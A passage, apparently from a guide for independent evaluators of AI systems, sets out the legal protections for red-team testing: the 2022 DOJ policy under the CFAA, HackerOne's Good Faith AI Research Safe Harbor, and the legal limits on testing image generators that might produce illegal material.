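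According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It's also unclear how far the policy covers someone who tests for harmful answers instead of conventional security flaws.

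HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, tried to close this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and offers researchers legal protection, but researchers testing a company that hasn't adopted it get no protection from the framework. In the guidance for its general safe harbour, HackerOne excludes research for extortion and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin. An evaluator should get the answer in writing, along with permission for the number of accounts and requests the test needs.

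Permission from the provider can't make every test lawful. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries whatever the reason, so an evaluator who attacks an image generator can't save every output for later review. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave any guidance on such material. FLARE-AI includes a question about it at the start and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the files. An evaluator whose test might produce illegal images needs legal advice before sending the first request, and may have to leave that category out of the test.
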